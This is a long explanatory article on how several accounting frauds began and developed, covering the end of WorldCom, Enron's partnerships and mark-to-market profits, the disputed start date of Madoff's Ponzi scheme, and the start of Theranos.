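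Sullivan had a reason to say the pressure came from above, but other evidence supports his account of the pressure on revenue. In June 2001 he left Ebbers a voicemail complaining that the revenue report already contained "accounting fluff" and that they were digging themselves into a huge hole. Three weeks later Ebbers sent a memo asking about the "one time events" they needed to meet their targets. The evidence that Ebbers knew about the capitalized costs is weaker. When a director asked, Sullivan said that Ebbers would have known the amount to within $100 million, and Yates said through his lawyer that he had heard Ebbers had approved the capitalization. The directors themselves found no direct evidence that Ebbers knew.

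Ebbers also had a personal motive. He had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares, and if the price fell too far, his lenders could demand repayment. From September 2000, the board approved loans and guarantees for him that grew to more than $400 million, so that he wouldn't have to sell his shares.

### How internal audit found the entries

Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit, which reported mostly to Sullivan and normally checked operations, not accounts. Her team nearly found the fraud in December 2001, when it received a chart that listed $2.3 billion of capital spending under "Corporate". An auditor asked what projects this covered. Soon afterwards someone revised the chart to remove most of the spending, and the team's final report gave the Corporate figure as $174 million.

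Ebbers resigned in April 2002. In late May, Cooper's team brought forward a second audit of capital spending, and a finance manager told them that part of a discrepancy came from "prepaid capacity". Sullivan asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter because he planned to "clean up" some things. She continued the audit. Once one of her managers, Gene Morse, had access to the ledger, he found the entries, which were easy to spot because the amounts were so large and round. As at Barings, discovery took very little time once somebody looked at the right records.

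On 17 June Cooper and a colleague asked Vinson about the entries. She referred them to Yates or Myers, and Yates referred them to Myers. Myers said he had no support for the entries and would not create any. He said he was uncomfortable with them, but they had been hard to stop once they began. Cooper had already alerted a member of the board's audit committee and the new outside auditors, KPMG. Sullivan argued to the board that WorldCom should not record the costs as expenses until the unused lines earned revenue, but KPMG rejected his argument. WorldCom fired Sullivan, announced the misstatement on 25 June, and filed for bankruptcy the next month.

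A jury convicted Ebbers on nine counts, and he began a 25-year sentence in September 2006, according to Fasken's *Why Bernie Ebbers Is Serving a 25 Year Jail Sentence*. Sullivan got five years, and Myers and Yates got a year and a day each. Fox News' *Ex-WorldCom Accountant Vinson Gets 5 Months* reported that Vinson got five months in prison and Normand got probation.

### Where the fraud began

The SEC changed its start date for the fraud as it learned more. In its June 2002 complaint, it said the scheme had begun no later than 2001, and by November it had moved the start back to at least 1999 in its case against the company. When it sued Sullivan and Ebbers personally, it used September 2000, around the time Sullivan says he told Ebbers that an adjustment would be improper.

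April 2000 is probably the best date for the start of the line-cost fraud. Before then, the people responsible for the international reserves thought they had money to spare, even if they chose a convenient moment to release it. That April they said they had none, and head office took the money anyway. Sullivan could have believed his claim about the company as a whole, but he never produced a calculation to support it. The start of the revenue fraud is harder to date. Notes from 1999 show staff calculating the gap between actual and target revenue and then choosing entries to fill it, and the first improper revenue entries date from the first quarter of that year.

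The earnings management may have stopped being legal even earlier, because the MCI managers were already breaking the rules when they saved surplus reserves for later. That practice did far less harm, but it got people used to treating reserves as a way to improve a bad quarter.

Probably no one planned the later stages in 1999. Myers and Yates dismissed the idea of capitalizing line costs when a colleague suggested it in July 2000, which they would hardly have done if Sullivan's team had intended it from the start. They also gave the operating managers months to find real savings in 2001, and didn't know where to put the $771 million when they first moved it. Executives were withholding figures from colleagues as early as 1999, which suggests that they had something to hide but not that they knew what they would do next.

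WorldCom's executives may have expected the Sprint merger to rescue them. The bankruptcy examiner concluded that it would have refilled the reserves (The Register, 2002), so drawing them down in 1999 could have looked temporary. There is no direct evidence that Sullivan was counting on the merger. But by spring 2002, after a year of capitalizing line costs, he intended to write off the false assets as part of a large restructuring charge, a one-time cost that companies announce when they reorganize.

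## Enron: aggressive accounting or deliberate deception

Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had misreported its profits and debts since 1997. It is harder to find a plain falsehood at the start of this case than at WorldCom, where accountants knowingly recorded phone bills as equipment. Much of Enron's false profit came from estimates that accounting rules let managers make, or from partnerships that its auditors, Arthur Andersen, had approved. But the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of those partnerships and made at least $30 million from them.

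Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, give the fullest account of the partnerships. The three Enron directors had about three months to investigate. Their lawyers interviewed more than 65 people but couldn't compel anyone to talk, and Fastow declined to answer most questions. Winokur had chaired the board committee that recommended one of the partnerships, so he left the judgements about the board to the other two.

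### Booking years of profit at once

Enron's gas-trading unit, then run by Jeffrey Skilling, signed contracts to supply gas for years ahead. Under ordinary accounting, it would have reported the profit on a contract as it delivered the gas. Under *mark-to-market accounting*, a company reports the whole profit it expects from a contract on the day it signs, then reports any later change in the contract's value as a gain or loss.

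Suppose a ten-year contract should earn $5 million a year. Ignoring interest, the company reports $50 million in the first year and nothing from that contract in the next nine, although the cash arrives over all ten years. To show 15% growth in the second year, it has to sign new contracts worth $57.5 million. If it also finds that the old contract will earn only $3 million a year, it must report a $20 million loss and needs $77.5 million of new contracts to reach the same target. A business journalist warned in May 1993 that Enron would have to keep doing more deals just to show the same income.

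In June 1991 Enron asked the SEC's staff not to object to its use of mark-to-market accounting, which was then unusual outside finance. The staff suggested publishing the new figures alongside the old ones until their reliability was known. Enron resisted, saying the estimates would not depend much on subjective judgement. On 30 January 1992 the staff agreed to the method, starting with the accounts for 1992. Twelve days later Enron replied that it would start with 1991 instead and that the effect on that year's profit was not material. Unnamed former employees later told a trade publication that two large contracts signed in late 1991 had raised profits considerably. If they were right, Enron's claim that the effect was not material may be the earliest false statement in the case, although nobody seems to have checked.

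Enron could look up the market price of gas for contracts lasting a few months, but for contracts lasting many years it often had to rely on its own forecast, known as a price curve. According to Hart Energy, an accountant who needs more revenue can "move the curve", raising the forecast on a deal to book more profit without supplying anything. Junior staff at Enron's retail energy unit also had a reason to be optimistic, since their bonuses depended on the full estimated value of the deals they signed.

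The method also produced profit without cash. The gas unit reported profits of $147 million in 1992 and $169 million in 1993, but some of that profit existed only on paper and the unit ran into cash-flow problems, according to *Expanding Gas Marketing*. In 2000, more than half of Enron's reported pre-tax profit of $1.41 billion came from gains it had not yet received in cash. By the spring of 2001, the retail unit apparently faced large losses on its old estimates, and Enron hid them by moving the unit's trading risks into its much larger wholesale business.

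### The 3% rule

Enron also needed money for power plants, pipelines and other investments that would take years to pay off. More borrowing would have threatened the credit rating its trading business depended on, and issuing new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron therefore put many investments into separate partnerships that could borrow in their own names.

Accountants call a partnership a *special purpose entity* when it exists to do one narrow job. Enron could leave an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and kept an investment worth at least 3% of the entity's assets at risk throughout. An entity with $100 million of assets therefore needed $3 million from an outsider who could lose it, and could borrow the other $97 million. If the entity failed the test, Enron had to *consolidate* it, which meant adding its debts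 and losses to Enron's own.

### JEDI and Chewco

In 1993 Enron set up a partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Enron put in $250 million of its own shares, and CalPERS put in $250 million of cash. Because they controlled JEDI jointly, Enron was entitled to keep JEDI's debt off its balance sheet without relying on the 3% rule. The profit Enron reported from JEDI was doubtful, because a company generally can't count a rise in its own share price as income. Enron nevertheless reported part of the gain on the Enron shares that JEDI held, including $126 million in the first quarter of 2000. When those shares fell in early 2001, it left out its $90 million portion of the loss.

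In November 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS's stake in their JEDI partnership for $383 million so that the fund would invest in a larger one. Without a new partner, Enron would have to consolidate JEDI in its own accounts. Fastow offered to run the replacement, Chewco. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, who worked for him, took the job instead. Kopper was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply, but he still needed the chairman's approval and apparently never got it.

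Enron and Kopper couldn't find outside investors. They borrowed $240 million from Barclays with Enron's guarantee and $132 million from JEDI itself, which left about $11.5 million, or 3%, to come from an independent owner. Kopper and his partner William Dodson put in $125,000. Barclays supplied the rest under documents worded so that the bank could call the money a loan and Enron could call it an investment. That was common at the time, but Barclays also insisted on $6.6 million of cash as security. The bank couldn't lose the secured money, so at most $4.9 million, or about 1.3%, was at risk. Chewco and JEDI both failed the 3% test, but Enron kept them off its books until 2001.

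Chewco mainly benefited Enron's reported results, but it also benefited Kopper, who collected about $2 million in fees for little apparent work. When Enron decided to buy Chewco out in 2000, its treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, suggested paying the investors $1 million. McMahon says Fastow instead agreed to $10 million. In September 2001 Enron paid Chewco a further $2.6 million for tax, although Enron's own lawyer had told Fastow that the company didn't owe the money.

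### The LJM partnerships

Fastow ran the next two partnerships openly. Enron's board approved LJM1 in June 1999 and LJM2 that October, knowing that Fastow, the company's chief financial officer, would be on both sides of every deal. He said the partnerships would give Enron a quick buyer for assets it wanted to sell. About 50 investors, including banks and pension funds, promised LJM2 a total of $394 million.

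In the second half of 1999, Enron sold the partnerships stakes in seven assets, each time shortly before a quarter closed. The sales took the assets off its balance sheet and in some cases produced a profit. Enron later bought five of them back. The partnerships made money every time, even when an asset seemed to have lost value. A real sale passes the risk to the buyer, but Powers and colleagues found some evidence that in three cases Enron had promised in advance that the buyer would not lose money. They also thought some of the repurchases could have innocent explanations. Fastow told directors that transactions with the partnerships had produced $229 million of Enron's $570 million in pre-tax earnings for the second half of 1999.

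Fastow also misled colleagues about his own stake. In early 2000 he negotiated the end of a deal between Enron and LJM1. Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, says Fastow told him that he had no interest in the Enron shares involved and was bargaining for his outside partners. Enron agreed to terms worth $30 million to LJM1's side. Fastow had put $25,000 into a partnership that shared in the proceeds, and about two months later his family foundation received $4.5 million. Two Enron employees each put in $5,800 and received $1 million.

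### Insuring itself with its own shares

The deal that Fastow ended had worked as insurance on Enron's 5.4 million shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had bought the shares for $10 million, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. It had agreed not to sell them before the end of the year, but it had to report every rise and fall in their price as profit or loss. No outsider would insure so large a holding at a reasonable price, so LJM1 set up a small entity that promised to buy the shares for $56 each in 2004.

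The entity owned $3.75 million in cash and 1.6 million Enron shares, supplied by Enron and worth roughly $130 million at the market price. If Rhythms shares fell to $10, the entity would owe Enron about $248 million, mostly payable in Enron shares, and it didn't have enough of them. Enron valued the entity's shares at only about $80 million because of restrictions on selling them, and valued its promise to pay at $104 million, so on Enron's own figures the entity began with debts greater than its assets. Vincent Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, says his analysts told the accounting staff in February or March 2000 that the entity had a 68% chance of being unable to pay.

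Enron nevertheless used the same idea on a larger scale in the *Raptors*, a set of entities that insured many of its investments in 2000 and 2001. In a simplified example, Enron owns technology shares worth $100 million. It gives the Raptor $100 million of its own shares, and LJM2 adds $4 million so that the entity appears to pass the 3% test. The Raptor promises to cover any fall in the value of the technology shares.

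Suppose Enron holds technology shares worth $100 million, and the Raptor has agreed to cover any fall in their value. If they fall to $60 million, Enron records $40 million due from the Raptor and reports no loss. The Raptor can pay only by handing back Enron's own shares, so Enron's shareholders still bear the loss. If the technology shares fall to $30 million and Enron's shares halve in price, the Raptor owes $70 million but has only $54 million. Enron must then either report the missing $16 million as a loss or give the Raptor more shares.

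The real Raptors reached this point within a year. In the second half of 2000 they supplied $532 million of Enron's reported pre-tax profit of $650 million. Then the prices of technology shares and Enron's own shares fell. In late March 2001 two Raptors were so short of assets that Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million. Just before the quarter ended, Enron gave the Raptors contracts for more than $800 million of its own shares, apparently without telling the board. Other employees said Skilling, by then chief executive, approved this, but he denied it. Powers and colleagues concluded that the Raptors had inflated profit by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. LJM2's investors also gained, because they took little risk and Enron paid them generously.

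### The announcements of October and November 2001

Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001. On 16 October it announced an after-tax loss of $544 million from ending them and from bad investments, and it cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Most of that cut corrected a separate error. Enron had given the Raptors shares in return for IOUs and counted the IOUs as equity, although nobody had paid for the shares.

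On 8 November Enron restated its accounts to consolidate JEDI, Chewco and the LJM1 entity that insured the Rhythms shares. The table gives the effect in millions of dollars.

| Year | Net profit first reported | Cut in profit | Cut in shareholders' equity | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 258 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 391 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 710 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 754 | 628 |

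The cut for 2000 is small because the restatement dealt with entities that had failed the 3% test and did not remove the Raptors' profits. It also left out loans that Enron had disguised as energy trades, which investigators later estimated at $7 billion to $8 billion. Typically, a bank paid Enron in advance for gas, and matching trades cancelled out the effect of any change in the gas price. Enron then owed the bank a fixed sum with interest, but it reported the bank's payment as cash earned by its trading business. The loans helped cover the cash shortage that mark-to-market profits had created.

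### The examiner and the trials

The bankruptcy court appointed Neal Batson, a lawyer, as examiner and asked him to investigate the special purpose entities, according to Cook's (2003) *Testimony of Philip Cook*, a statement to senators by one of Batson's partners. In the last of his four reports, Batson concluded that Skilling and Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, had both breached their duty to supervise several of the entities, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*. He also thought Lay could owe $94 million for illegally repaying a company loan in Enron shares. Failing to supervise is a much less serious charge than planning a fraud, but Batson was deciding who could be sued, not who had committed a crime.

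In May 2006, a jury convicted Skilling of conspiracy, securities fraud, lying to auditors and insider trading, and the judge sentenced him to 292 months in prison. The jury also convicted Lay, but he died that July before he could be sentenced or appeal, and the judge vacated his conviction. Skilling had long denied any impropriety, and his spokeswoman said in 2002 that the directors' findings supported him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

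One of the prosecutors' theories was that Skilling had deprived Enron of his "honest services". In 2010 the Supreme Court limited that crime to bribes and kickbacks, which invalidated the theory in his case (SCOTUSblog, *Skilling v. United States*). The jury had not said which theory its conspiracy verdict rested on, but a federal appeals court found that letting it consider the invalid one was a harmless error. The court upheld every conviction and ordered a new sentence (Fifth Circuit, 2011).

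Fastow had kept a list, known as Global Galactic, of side promises to protect the LJM partnerships from losses. He told investigators he did not think he had discussed it with Skilling, but the FBI left this out of its interview reports. According to *The Fifth Circuit rules in the Skilling appeal*, a blog post on the 2009 opinion, the appeals court called the omission "troubling" but did not overturn the verdict. The evidence that Skilling knew of those promises is therefore weaker than the list of convictions suggests.

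### A slide or a plan

One reading is that Enron slid into fraud. It began with a method the SEC had accepted, stretched the estimates, and then needed partnerships to hide the results of its bad investments. The accounting for Chewco fits this reading well. The people working on it knew in November 1997 that their temporary financing broke the 3% rule, and they meant to replace it with compliant financing by the end of the year. They couldn't find investors, and the deal they signed on 30 December still fell short. Powers and colleagues thought the errors behind the November 2001 restatement were apparently unintentional, and pointed out that anyone acting for Enron had every reason to meet the 3% rule.

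On the other reading, Fastow planned his self-dealing, and Enron's executives and bankers planned the disguised loans. The self-dealing goes back at least to Chewco. Prosecutors alleged that in 1997 Fastow and Kopper also controlled a company that bought part of Enron's wind farms. The loans needed banks, matching contracts and, in one case, a secret guarantee, so excessive optimism about gas prices can't explain them. In December 2000 a shell company borrowed $200 million from Citigroup to buy a stake in a joint venture from Enron. Enron reported a profit on the sale without disclosing that it had guaranteed the full price.

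Fastow's gains alone would largely explain why Schrand and Zechman put Enron, with Adelphia, HealthSouth and Tyco, in the quarter of their cases they classed as deliberate. But the gains are much weaker evidence about the rest of Enron, because its accounts would probably have been almost as false if he had taken nothing. He could charge so much because Enron badly wanted a buyer to take assets off its books at the end of a financial quarter.

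Most of Enron's false accounting seems to have developed gradually. Mark-to-market profits depended on forecasts, which were a matter of judgement until somebody raised one to reach a target, and there is no good evidence of when that first happened. The disguised loans were deliberate, but each met a need for cash or profit at the time, so they are weak evidence of an overall plan.

The Raptors are the hardest part to classify. Andersen approved them, and in May 2000 a board committee heard that they carried a risk of "accounting scrutiny" but that Andersen was comfortable with them. Yet if Kaminski is right, the accounting staff had learned only months earlier that the Rhythms entity would probably fail. By March 2001, when Enron added more shares instead of reporting the loss, the people who arranged this must have known they were hiding it.

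Fastow also had a way out of LJM2, because Kopper resigned from Enron in July 2001 and bought Fastow's interest. Enron had no similar way out of the Raptors, which could recover only if Enron's share price did.

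## Madoff and the dispute over when his fraud began

Bernard Madoff admitted his fraud, but when it began is disputed. He said his Ponzi scheme started in the early 1990s. Prosecutors, a former employee, three authors and the trustee recovering money for his customers all put it earlier, some of them by two or three decades. His date suggests that he was a successful businessman who got into trouble in his fifties, while the earliest dates suggest that he defrauded clients for nearly his whole career.

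### Two businesses in one firm

Madoff opened his firm in 1960. He also helped build the NASDAQ exchange and served as its chairman. The firm had two sides. The trading side, which staff called House 5, bought and sold securities for the firm's own account and as a *market maker*, a dealer who is always ready to buy or sell a security and earns the small difference between the buying and selling prices. Its trades were real, and its main computer system handled about 400,000 of them a day. The investment advisory side, which staff called House 17, took clients' money and claimed to invest it.

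*Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky* (Dubinsky, 2024), by a forensic accountant hired by the trustee's lawyers, gives the most detailed account of how the advisory side worked. House 17, the advisory side's computer system, had an internet connection but no link to any exchange or to the central depository that records who owns American shares. The depository's records matched the trading side's deals and contained none of the advisory side's. On 31 October 2005, the firm held 20 of a particular stock index option, but its clients' statements listed 658,342, according to *Trustee's Statement of Material Facts in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (Picard, 2025).

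Madoff told the court that the trading side was legitimate and covered its own costs. But Dubinsky found that clients' money was reaching the trading side as early as the 1970s, and he thinks it could not have survived past 2002 without that money. Enrica Cotellessa-Pitz, the firm's controller, admitted when she pleaded guilty that clients' money had inflated the trading side's revenue and hidden its losses.

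### How the firm made backdated trades

Until the early 1990s, most clients' statements showed a strategy called *convertible arbitrage*. Some companies issue preferred shares that the owner can exchange for a fixed number of ordinary shares. If a preferred share costs less than those ordinary shares, a trader can buy it, sell the ordinary shares and keep the difference. These differences are usually small and don't last, so finding them in time takes skill, though anyone can find them afterwards in old newspapers.

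David Kugel traded convertible securities for the firm's own account. He testified that about once a week the advisory staff gave him a sum of money, a number of weeks and a percentage, and he looked up past prices that would have produced that profit. The staff kept the details on index cards, about 1,100 of which survive. Dubinsky found the adding-machine tape with the staff's calculations for a trade that appeared on a retirement plan's statement in August 1983.

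1. The staff had about $193,600 to "invest", and old prices showed preferred shares in Flagship Banks at $38.50. That bought 5,028 shares for $193,578.
2. The target return was 2.5% a month. Over six weeks, counting four weeks to a month, the profit had to be $7,259.18.
3. The preferred shares converted into 6,487 ordinary shares, which therefore had to sell for about $30.96 each.
4. Shares traded in eighths of a dollar at the time, so nobody could have sold at $30.96. The staff recorded 4,250 shares sold at $31 and 2,237 at $30.875, and added $19.45 for a leftover fraction of a share.
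5. The recorded profit came to $7,258.83, which was 35 cents short of the target.

Madoff's staff chose the profit first, then picked trade prices that would produce it. Computer programs later did the arithmetic and printed the trade confirmations.

In the early 1990s the firm moved most clients to a second imaginary strategy, called *split-strike conversion*. Madoff said he was buying shares in very large companies and using options to limit both gains and losses. Frank DiPascali, who ran these accounts, admitted choosing the prices with hindsight. If an account was behind its target near the end of a year, the staff gave it extra fake trades, a practice they called "schtupping". They also had software to revise and reprint old statements, and they printed fake depository reports to show auditors and the SEC.

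### Madoff's date: the early 1990s

At his 2009 plea hearing, Madoff said that to the best of his recollection his fraud began in the early 1990s (transcript, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York). He said the country was in recession, but big institutions that had committed money to him still expected to beat the market. He felt he had to satisfy them, he said, so he claimed to be using a strategy called split-strike conversion.

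Madoff later narrowed the date to a crisis in 1992 and said other people had pushed him into crime. Jim Campbell, who heard this story while working on his book *Madoff Talks*, didn't believe it. Fortune (2021) quotes his conclusion that by 1992 the scheme had been running "perhaps for a couple of decades". Diana Henriques, who interviewed Madoff for her own book, also thinks he lied to her. She told the Carnegie Council (2011) that he insisted the fraud began in the early 1990s even after she showed him evidence against it.

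Madoff's date matches a change at his firm. In 1992 the SEC investigated Avellino & Bienes, an accounting firm that had been placing its investors' money with him, and he then moved clients from convertible arbitrage to split-strike conversion. His statement in court was mostly about split-strike conversion. He mentioned defrauding other clients but did not say when that began. His date may therefore be roughly accurate for the split-strike accounts, but not for the whole fraud, because the retirement plan's false profit came about nine years earlier.

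### The 1980s and the 1987 crash

At the same hearing, prosecutors said the scheme began "at least as early as the 1980s" and that they did not entirely agree with Madoff's description of what he had done. They left open the possibility that the fraud began earlier.

Frank DiPascali, who joined the firm in 1975 straight from high school, pleaded guilty in August 2009. According to Dubinsky, he admitted learning of the fraud in the late 1980s or early 1990s. His admission shows that the fraud existed by then but gives little indication of when it started, since an employee can work beside a fraud for years before he understands it. DiPascali also had a reason to give a late date, because it shortened the time he had knowingly taken part.

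It is unclear how the stock market crash of October 1987 affected the fraud. Frightened clients might have withdrawn enough money to make a manageable shortfall unmanageable. If so, the crash would have made the fraud much harder to end, but would not have started it. Clients' statements contain impossible trades from both before and after the crash. On 9 January 1985, for example, one set of clients supposedly bought bonds in the publisher Macmillan with a face value of $1.4 million, but none of those bonds traded on the exchange that day. The firm also claimed to have traded about 5,000 times as many of one Westinghouse bond on 28 November 1989 as the whole market did.

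### The early 1970s

Kugel is the main witness for a much earlier start. When he pleaded guilty in November 2011, he said he had helped create "fake, backdated trades" since the early 1970s. The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 22166* (2011) alleges that Madoff himself first asked Kugel for these trades, and that some of them copied successful trades the firm had made for itself. According to InvestmentNews' *Third Madoff employee avoids prison sentence*, Kugel said that Annette Bongiorno, who ran many of the oldest accounts, first approached him in the early 1970s, but that he did not discover the scheme, and his own part in it, until around 1977.

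These dates are compatible if Kugel spent several years supplying old prices without understanding what they were for. That is possible, though in his guilty plea he said the trades were fake from the beginning and did not mention the delay. He testified against his former colleagues and avoided prison, so he had something to gain by pleasing prosecutors. But his early date lengthened his own part in the fraud, which makes him more believable on this point than Madoff or DiPascali.

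Dubinsky tested the convertible trades against old market records, starting with trades from November 1978. In one sample of 432 trades, 407 were larger than the entire reported market volume that day. Of 582 purchase prices he tested, 76% fell outside the range in which the security had traded. The tests were limited because market data were missing for another 165 trades, and because reported volume could be too low, since some bonds were traded off the exchanges.

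Other errors in the statements are harder to explain away:

- Macmillan had converted all of its bonds into shares in January 1985, yet clients' statements showed them holding the bonds until 14 March.
- In February 1992 the firm claimed to have bought $61 million of a drug wholesaler's bonds when only $53.2 million existed.
- Cooper Industries split its shares in two in 1980, but the advisory staff missed the split. When they pretended to convert one client's preferred shares, they credited 12,938 ordinary shares instead of 25,876.

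A client who really owned the Cooper shares would have received all of them. These errors and the 1983 tape leave very little doubt that the fraud was running by the end of 1978.

The evidence is weaker for earlier years. Dubinsky writes that the firm's statements go back to the 1970s but that some records no longer exist, and his market tests go back only to late 1978. He says his opinions don't depend on Kugel's testimony, but that testimony is the best reason to date the start of the fraud to the early 1970s rather than the late 1970s.

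### The 1962 loan

In his 2024 book *Madoff: The Final Word*, the journalist Richard Behar dates the start of the fraud to soon after Madoff opened his firm in 1960. The public radio station WFDD reports that Behar received about 50 phone calls and hundreds of emails from Madoff in prison, and that he also interviewed prosecutors and FBI agents because he didn't trust what Madoff told him.

In 1962 Madoff's clients lost money on investments he had made for them. He borrowed $30,000 to make up the losses and hid them from the clients. This was deceptive because clients who thought he had avoided the losses would have trusted him with more money. He described the same problem in court in 2009, when he said he had felt compelled to meet his clients' expectations.

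In 1962, the clients' money was there. If their accounts were $30,000 short and Madoff made up the difference with borrowed money, every client could have withdrawn in full. He owed his lender, but no client's money was funding another's profits. Someone already running a Ponzi scheme would have had less need of a loan, because he could have used other clients' deposits. The episode shows that Madoff was willing to hide a bad result early in his career, but not that he was still doing so in 1963 or 1968. The next good evidence comes from Kugel.

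### Who gains from each date

Madoff gained little in court by choosing a late date, since he still received the maximum sentence of 150 years. But the date made more of his career look honest and protected his family. His brother joined the firm in 1965 and his sons in the 1980s, so by his account all three joined an honest business.

Madoff's former employees had different interests in the dispute. Bongiorno had worked for him since 1968, so if the early trades were real, more than twenty years of her work would have been innocent. An early date could have helped Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, two programmers who stood trial with her, because they joined in 1990 and 1991 and could have said the firm's odd methods were already routine. DiPascali, who faced up to 125 years in prison, mostly needed to be useful to prosecutors. Fortune reported before his plea that he was offering to describe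 the scheme and name others in return for a shorter sentence.

The trustee, Irving Picard, and some customers have the most money at stake in this dispute. Suppose a woman gave Madoff $100,000 in 1981, her statements showed $400,000 by 1992, and she withdrew $300,000 after that. She took out $200,000 more than she put in. If no trade was ever real, that $200,000 belonged to other customers, and the trustee may be able to sue her for what she withdrew in the last few years before the fraud collapsed. If the trades were real until 1992, Madoff owed her $400,000 by then, and she is still owed $100,000.

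Customers in her position therefore benefit if the early trades were real. Since 2016, the lawyer Helen Chaitman has asked for access to a database of 30 million documents from Madoff's offices to look for records that link real securities to the advisory clients' cash. BusinessLIVE (2018) quotes her as saying that the database would disprove what Picard has said throughout the case.

Chaitman would need to show that the firm used a client's money to buy a security and held it for that client. Finding a real trade would not be enough, because the trading side made real trades every day, and some of the fake ones copied them. The firm also bought real Treasury bills with clients' pooled cash, but DiPascali testified that it did so to earn interest on the bank balance. Dubinsky compared these bills with the ones on clients' statements and found that none matched.

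Dubinsky isn't neutral either. The trustee's lawyers hired him and he charges $1,350 an hour, although he says his fee doesn't depend on his findings. But anyone can check his strongest evidence against old share prices, so it matters less who paid him.

### What the courts have decided

No court seems to have ruled on when the fraud began, probably because none has needed to. Judge Denny Chin accepted Madoff's plea after prosecutors said his admissions covered every element of the crimes, even though they disputed his account of when the fraud began. At the trial of Bongiorno, O'Hara, Perez and two other employees, prosecutors said there had never been any trading for clients. The jury convicted all five in March 2014, but it did not have to decide what had happened in 1970.

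The important dates in the bankruptcy are much later. Picard's lawyers asked Dubinsky to test whether the firm was insolvent by 11 December 2002, six years before it collapsed. He concluded that it was, and probably had been for decades.

In 2010 a bankruptcy judge approved Picard's method of calculating what each customer was owed, which was to subtract withdrawals from deposits. Picard's accountants could apply it only from April 1981, because earlier statements didn't give a dollar value for the securities. The method treats every profit after that date as false, but it doesn't settle when the first false profit appeared.

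### Why $65 billion and $19.7 billion are both right

When Madoff was arrested, his clients' statements showed balances totaling nearly $65 billion, including decades of invented profits. Picard says that the firm actually had $530 million of assets and owed $19.7 billion. The $19.7 billion is mostly money that customers had deposited and not yet withdrawn.

If the final statement of the woman in the example showed $500,000, her account would add $500,000 to the first total and nothing to the second, because she had already withdrawn more than she paid in. Her neighbour, who paid in $500,000 in 2007 and withdrew nothing, would add at least $500,000 to both.

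The firm had over $64 billion less than it had told its clients, and about $19 billion less than it owed them. The first figure measures how large the lie had become, and the second is a better guide to how much money people lost.

Picard also reports that 97% of the money paid into the advisory side's main bank account came directly from customers. The other 3% was income from investing that money, mainly for short periods, and none came from selling securities for clients. This is very strong evidence of a Ponzi scheme, but only for the period from December 1998, when the surviving bank records begin.

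### What a start date can show

An early start does not prove that Madoff planned the fraud. If Kugel is right, Madoff was reporting false profits to clients by the early 1970s. But he may have started by covering one bad quarter for a family friend, then continued because the client expected the same return every quarter. He would have known that each statement was false without having planned to keep issuing them for 35 years.

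Even if the fraud began late, Madoff may have planned it. By the early 1990s he was famous and knew how brokers, auditors and regulators checked a trade. By his own account, he told clients that he would use split-strike conversion but never bought them any of the shares or options. He also told people that the trades took place overseas. If he never intended to make the trades, the split-strike accounts were a designed fraud, even if he expected to end it soon. His version, though meant to make him look better, therefore describes something closer to a plan than Kugel's does.

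Other evidence would be more useful than a start date for judging whether Madoff planned the fraud. If he did, there would be traces from before the first false profit, such as forged forms prepared before any client had paid, or a way for him to leave with the money. Using clients' deposits to support the trading side from the first day would also suggest a plan. If he drifted into it, there should be a period when he really bought securities for his advisory clients, and the first false trades should appear in accounts that had just lost money. The false profits would probably start small and irregular.

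The surviving evidence is mixed. By 1983 the staff were working to a target of 2.5% a month, or about 30% a year, far more than anyone would need to cover an occasional loss. Clients' money was also reaching the trading side in the 1970s, which suggests that Madoff may have wanted the deposits as cheap funding for his firm, though it doesn't show that this was his purpose when he started. But he seems to have had no way out. Fortune reports that he could at one point have sold the market-making business for as much as $3 billion, but that any buyer would have examined the books and found the fraud.

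Madoff's fraud probably began in the early 1970s as a smaller deception, and he then planned the split-strike accounts around 1992. The evidence that he planned those accounts is much stronger than the evidence for the 1970s start. Confirming or ruling out the earlier start would require bank records showing whether Madoff ever bought securities with his earliest clients' deposits.

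## Theranos: from hopeful claims to systematic concealment

Elizabeth Holmes was really trying to build the product she sold, whereas Madoff never bought the shares he told clients he was buying for them. She founded Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, in 2003 after leaving college in her second year, and hoped to replace tubes of blood from a vein with a few drops from a fingertip. Theranos eventually offered the public more than 200 tests, but its own device never ran more than 12 of them for patients. The fraud at Theranos mostly concealed the tests that the device couldn't do, while the frauds at Barings and Madoff's firm concealed a shortfall of money.

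Most of the evidence comes from two documents. The first is a civil complaint in which the SEC (2018) traced Holmes's claims from 2010 onwards. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations (Fortune, 2018), so no court tested them in that case. The second is *USA v. Holmes*, in which Nguyen (2025) summarized the testimony from two criminal trials. Nguyen is a judge on the federal appeals court that upheld the convictions of Holmes and of Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, who was Theranos's president and, from 2004 to 2016, Holmes's romantic partner.

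### Forecasts, exaggerations and false statements

A founder who says her device will run 200 tests next year is making a forecast, which may be wrong but isn't a lie if she believes it. If the army has agreed to look at the device and she says she does a lot of work with the army, she is exaggerating something real. If she says soldiers already use the device, and they don't, she is making a false statement of present fact.

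If the engineers had finished the device a year later and it had worked perfectly, the forecast would have been right but late. The statement about the soldiers would still have been false, because they did not have the device at the time. The SEC took a similar line when it announced its case, with Fortune quoting the principle that innovators must tell investors what their technology "can do today", as well as what they hope it will do.

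### The first device, 2003 to 2009

Theranos spent its first five years developing a small analyser and helping drug companies with clinical trials, according to the SEC. The earliest version could run only a few tests. The version Theranos later used for patients, the Edison, handled one sample at a time and could run only immunochemistry tests, which use antibodies to detect a particular substance such as a pregnancy hormone. Many routine tests, including those for cholesterol, normally need other methods.

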